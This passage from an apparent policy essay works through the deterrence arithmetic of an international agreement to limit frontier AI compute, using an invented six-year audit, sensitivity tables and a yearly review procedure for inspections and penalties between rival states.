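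Gan omits false alarms, renegotiation and the possibility that a state builds more chips because of the agreement. Some of these omissions make an agreement look easier to sustain than it would be. But Gan also omits repeated renewals, which could make an agreement easier to sustain.

In the model, the only penalty for cheating is a return to racing. If a cheater who was caught also lost trade or other benefits worth 0.5, its payoff would fall from 1.0 to 0.5, and the critical window would shrink from 6.89 months to 5.4. Matched safety research helps about as much. A test of a real agreement should therefore count every penalty the rival would face.

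### An invented six-year audit

A simpler calculation can combine the penalties. Cankaya adopts a rule from cryptography, under which cheating is deterred when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Suppose a rival would gain 10 by cheating, and inspectors have a 0.6 chance of detecting it. If they do, it loses 6 because the supplier stops restraining its own AI program, and 2 in shared benefits. It also suffers a supply penalty, which is 15 in the first year and falls by 3 each year as its chip industry grows. In year one, the expected penalty is

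0.6 × (6 + 2 + 15) = 13.8

The last column of the table shows the result if governments strengthen the other parts in three equal steps from year four. By year six, the chance of detection reaches 0.8, and the rival loses 8 from the end of restraint and 5 from the lost benefits.

| Year | Supply penalty | Expected penalty if nothing else changes | Expected penalty with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
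| 1 | 15 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 6.6 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 10.4 |

If nothing else changes, compliance stops paying in year four, when a supply cutoff would still hurt the rival. With the replacements it keeps paying, and by year six it does so without any supply penalty:

0.8 × (8 + 5) = 10.4

If governments introduced all the replacements in year six, the agreement would be too weak from year four until then. The rival could also foresee this and start preparing before year four.

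### How small errors change the answer

A margin of 0.4 in year six is too thin to rely on. Each row below changes one assumption for that year.

| Change in year six | Expected penalty | Expected gain | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 10 | Yes |
| Chance of detection is 0.76 | 9.9 | 10 | No |
| Lost benefits are worth 4 | 9.6 | 10 | No |
| Cheating gains 11 | 10.4 | 11 | No |
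| The supplier imposes the penalties only 95% of the time | 9.9 | 10 | No |
| A breakout takes six months, not a year | 7.2 | 10 | No |
| False alarms bring the full penalty in 5% of years | 9.8 above what an honest state expects | 10 | No |
| Catching a cheater undoes half its gain | 10.4 | 6 | Yes |

Errors also compound. If the first estimates put both the chance of detection and the losses 10% too high, compliance without replacements stops being worthwhile in year two. If both were 10% too low, it stays worthwhile through year four. If the gain, the chance of detection and the total loss are each uncertain by 10% (one standard deviation), and the errors are independent, compliance has only about a 60% chance of being worthwhile in year six. To be 90% sure, the designers would need an expected penalty of about 12.5.

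The chance of detection is probably the hardest of these to estimate. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up by the AI Futures Project, says the team remains uncertain about covert projects and that its members have different intuitions. A reader's comment there quotes the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, a 14-fold range, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. After decades of nuclear inspections, the IAEA's safeguards glossary still calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", though the agency expects better detection to deter more. The audit is therefore more useful for identifying which part of an agreement needs strengthening than for proving that a rival will comply.

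The speed of a breakout matters as much as the yearly chance of detecting it. If inspectors are equally likely to catch a breakout in any month, a 0.8 chance of detection over a year means about 0.13 in one month and only 0.55 over six months. Gan's shrinking window therefore affects the audit, because the same inspectors can do equally good work every year and still deter the rival less as it needs less time to finish.

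Early detection also helps by reducing the cheater's gain. In a basic model from Avenhaus's *Applications of Inspection Games* (2004), a state caught by inspectors keeps none of its gain. Under that rule, the rival in the audit would expect to gain only 4 in the first year, and compliance would pay in all six years even without replacements. At the other extreme, Daley points out that catching a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A drafter who doesn't know which case applies should assume that the cheater keeps its gain.

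Avenhaus also calculates how much an inspection partway through the year lowers the penalty needed to deter cheating. Suppose a thorough inspection at the end of each year always finds a breach, and a cheater gains 10 over a full year. The penalty must then be at least 10. Adding one well-timed earlier inspection that never misses a breach lowers the required penalty to 5. If the earlier inspection misses half of all breaches, it still lowers the required penalty to 6.7, and the best time for it is four months into the year.

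False alarms make compliance less attractive because they punish a rival that complies. In year six, a false-alarm rate above about 3% would make cheating the better choice if every alarm brought the full penalty of 13. If the response instead began with a site visit, which carries a penalty of 1, and escalated from there, compliance would remain the better choice even at a 10% rate. Cankaya adds that a mismatch in the records may come from a software fault or a random hardware error. A cheater can use such faults as an excuse, so the two sides need an agreed procedure for determining whether an anomaly was accidental or deliberate.

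### A yearly review

Each government should run the audit for itself and for the other, because the supplier may also reach a year in which cheating pays. They can take the steps in this order:

1. Estimate how long a breakout starting today would take, given the rival's chips, factories and algorithms. The IAEA uses a similar measure, conversion time, for how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components. Its inspection goals also include a detection time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. If the breakout time has halved, the old inspection schedule is too slow.
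2. Estimate the chance of detection within that time. Teams should try to hide chips or training runs from the inspectors, and other teams should repeat the tests. Daley recommends agreeing on the methods of cheating to test beforehand and reporting a range of results. Otherwise, opponents of the agreement can treat every imaginable form of cheating as proof that inspection is useless.
3. Count only the penalties that somebody is ready to impose. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what response would deter a violator once inspectors have found a breach, and an agreement cannot leave that open. A supply penalty should drop out of the calculation once the rival could gain more chips by cheating than a cutoff would take away.
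4. Update the gain from cheating. New algorithms, or evidence that a short lead has become decisive, can raise it even if neither side has added a chip.
5. Repeat the calculation for the next three years, with a pessimistic value for every input. If compliance fails in year four and a new inspection system takes two years to build, work has to begin by year two.
6. Check that the agreement is still worth its cost to both sides. More monitoring may fix the fifth step and fail this one.
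7. Repair the weakest part first. In year six of the example, raising the chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 1.3 to the expected penalty, while an extra unit of shared benefits adds 0.8. The better choice depends on which is easier to obtain.
8. If no repair will be ready in time, change the agreement before the failing year. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time or an earlier scheduled restart. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it remains unclear which conditions should decide when states relax the limits, so negotiators should settle this while both sides still want the agreement to last.

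The two governments can share the results of the detection tests, since both need to trust the inspectors. They have less reason to share their estimates of each other's gains and losses. If an official audit shows that compliance will stop being worthwhile in year four, a rival that reads it can prepare for that year.
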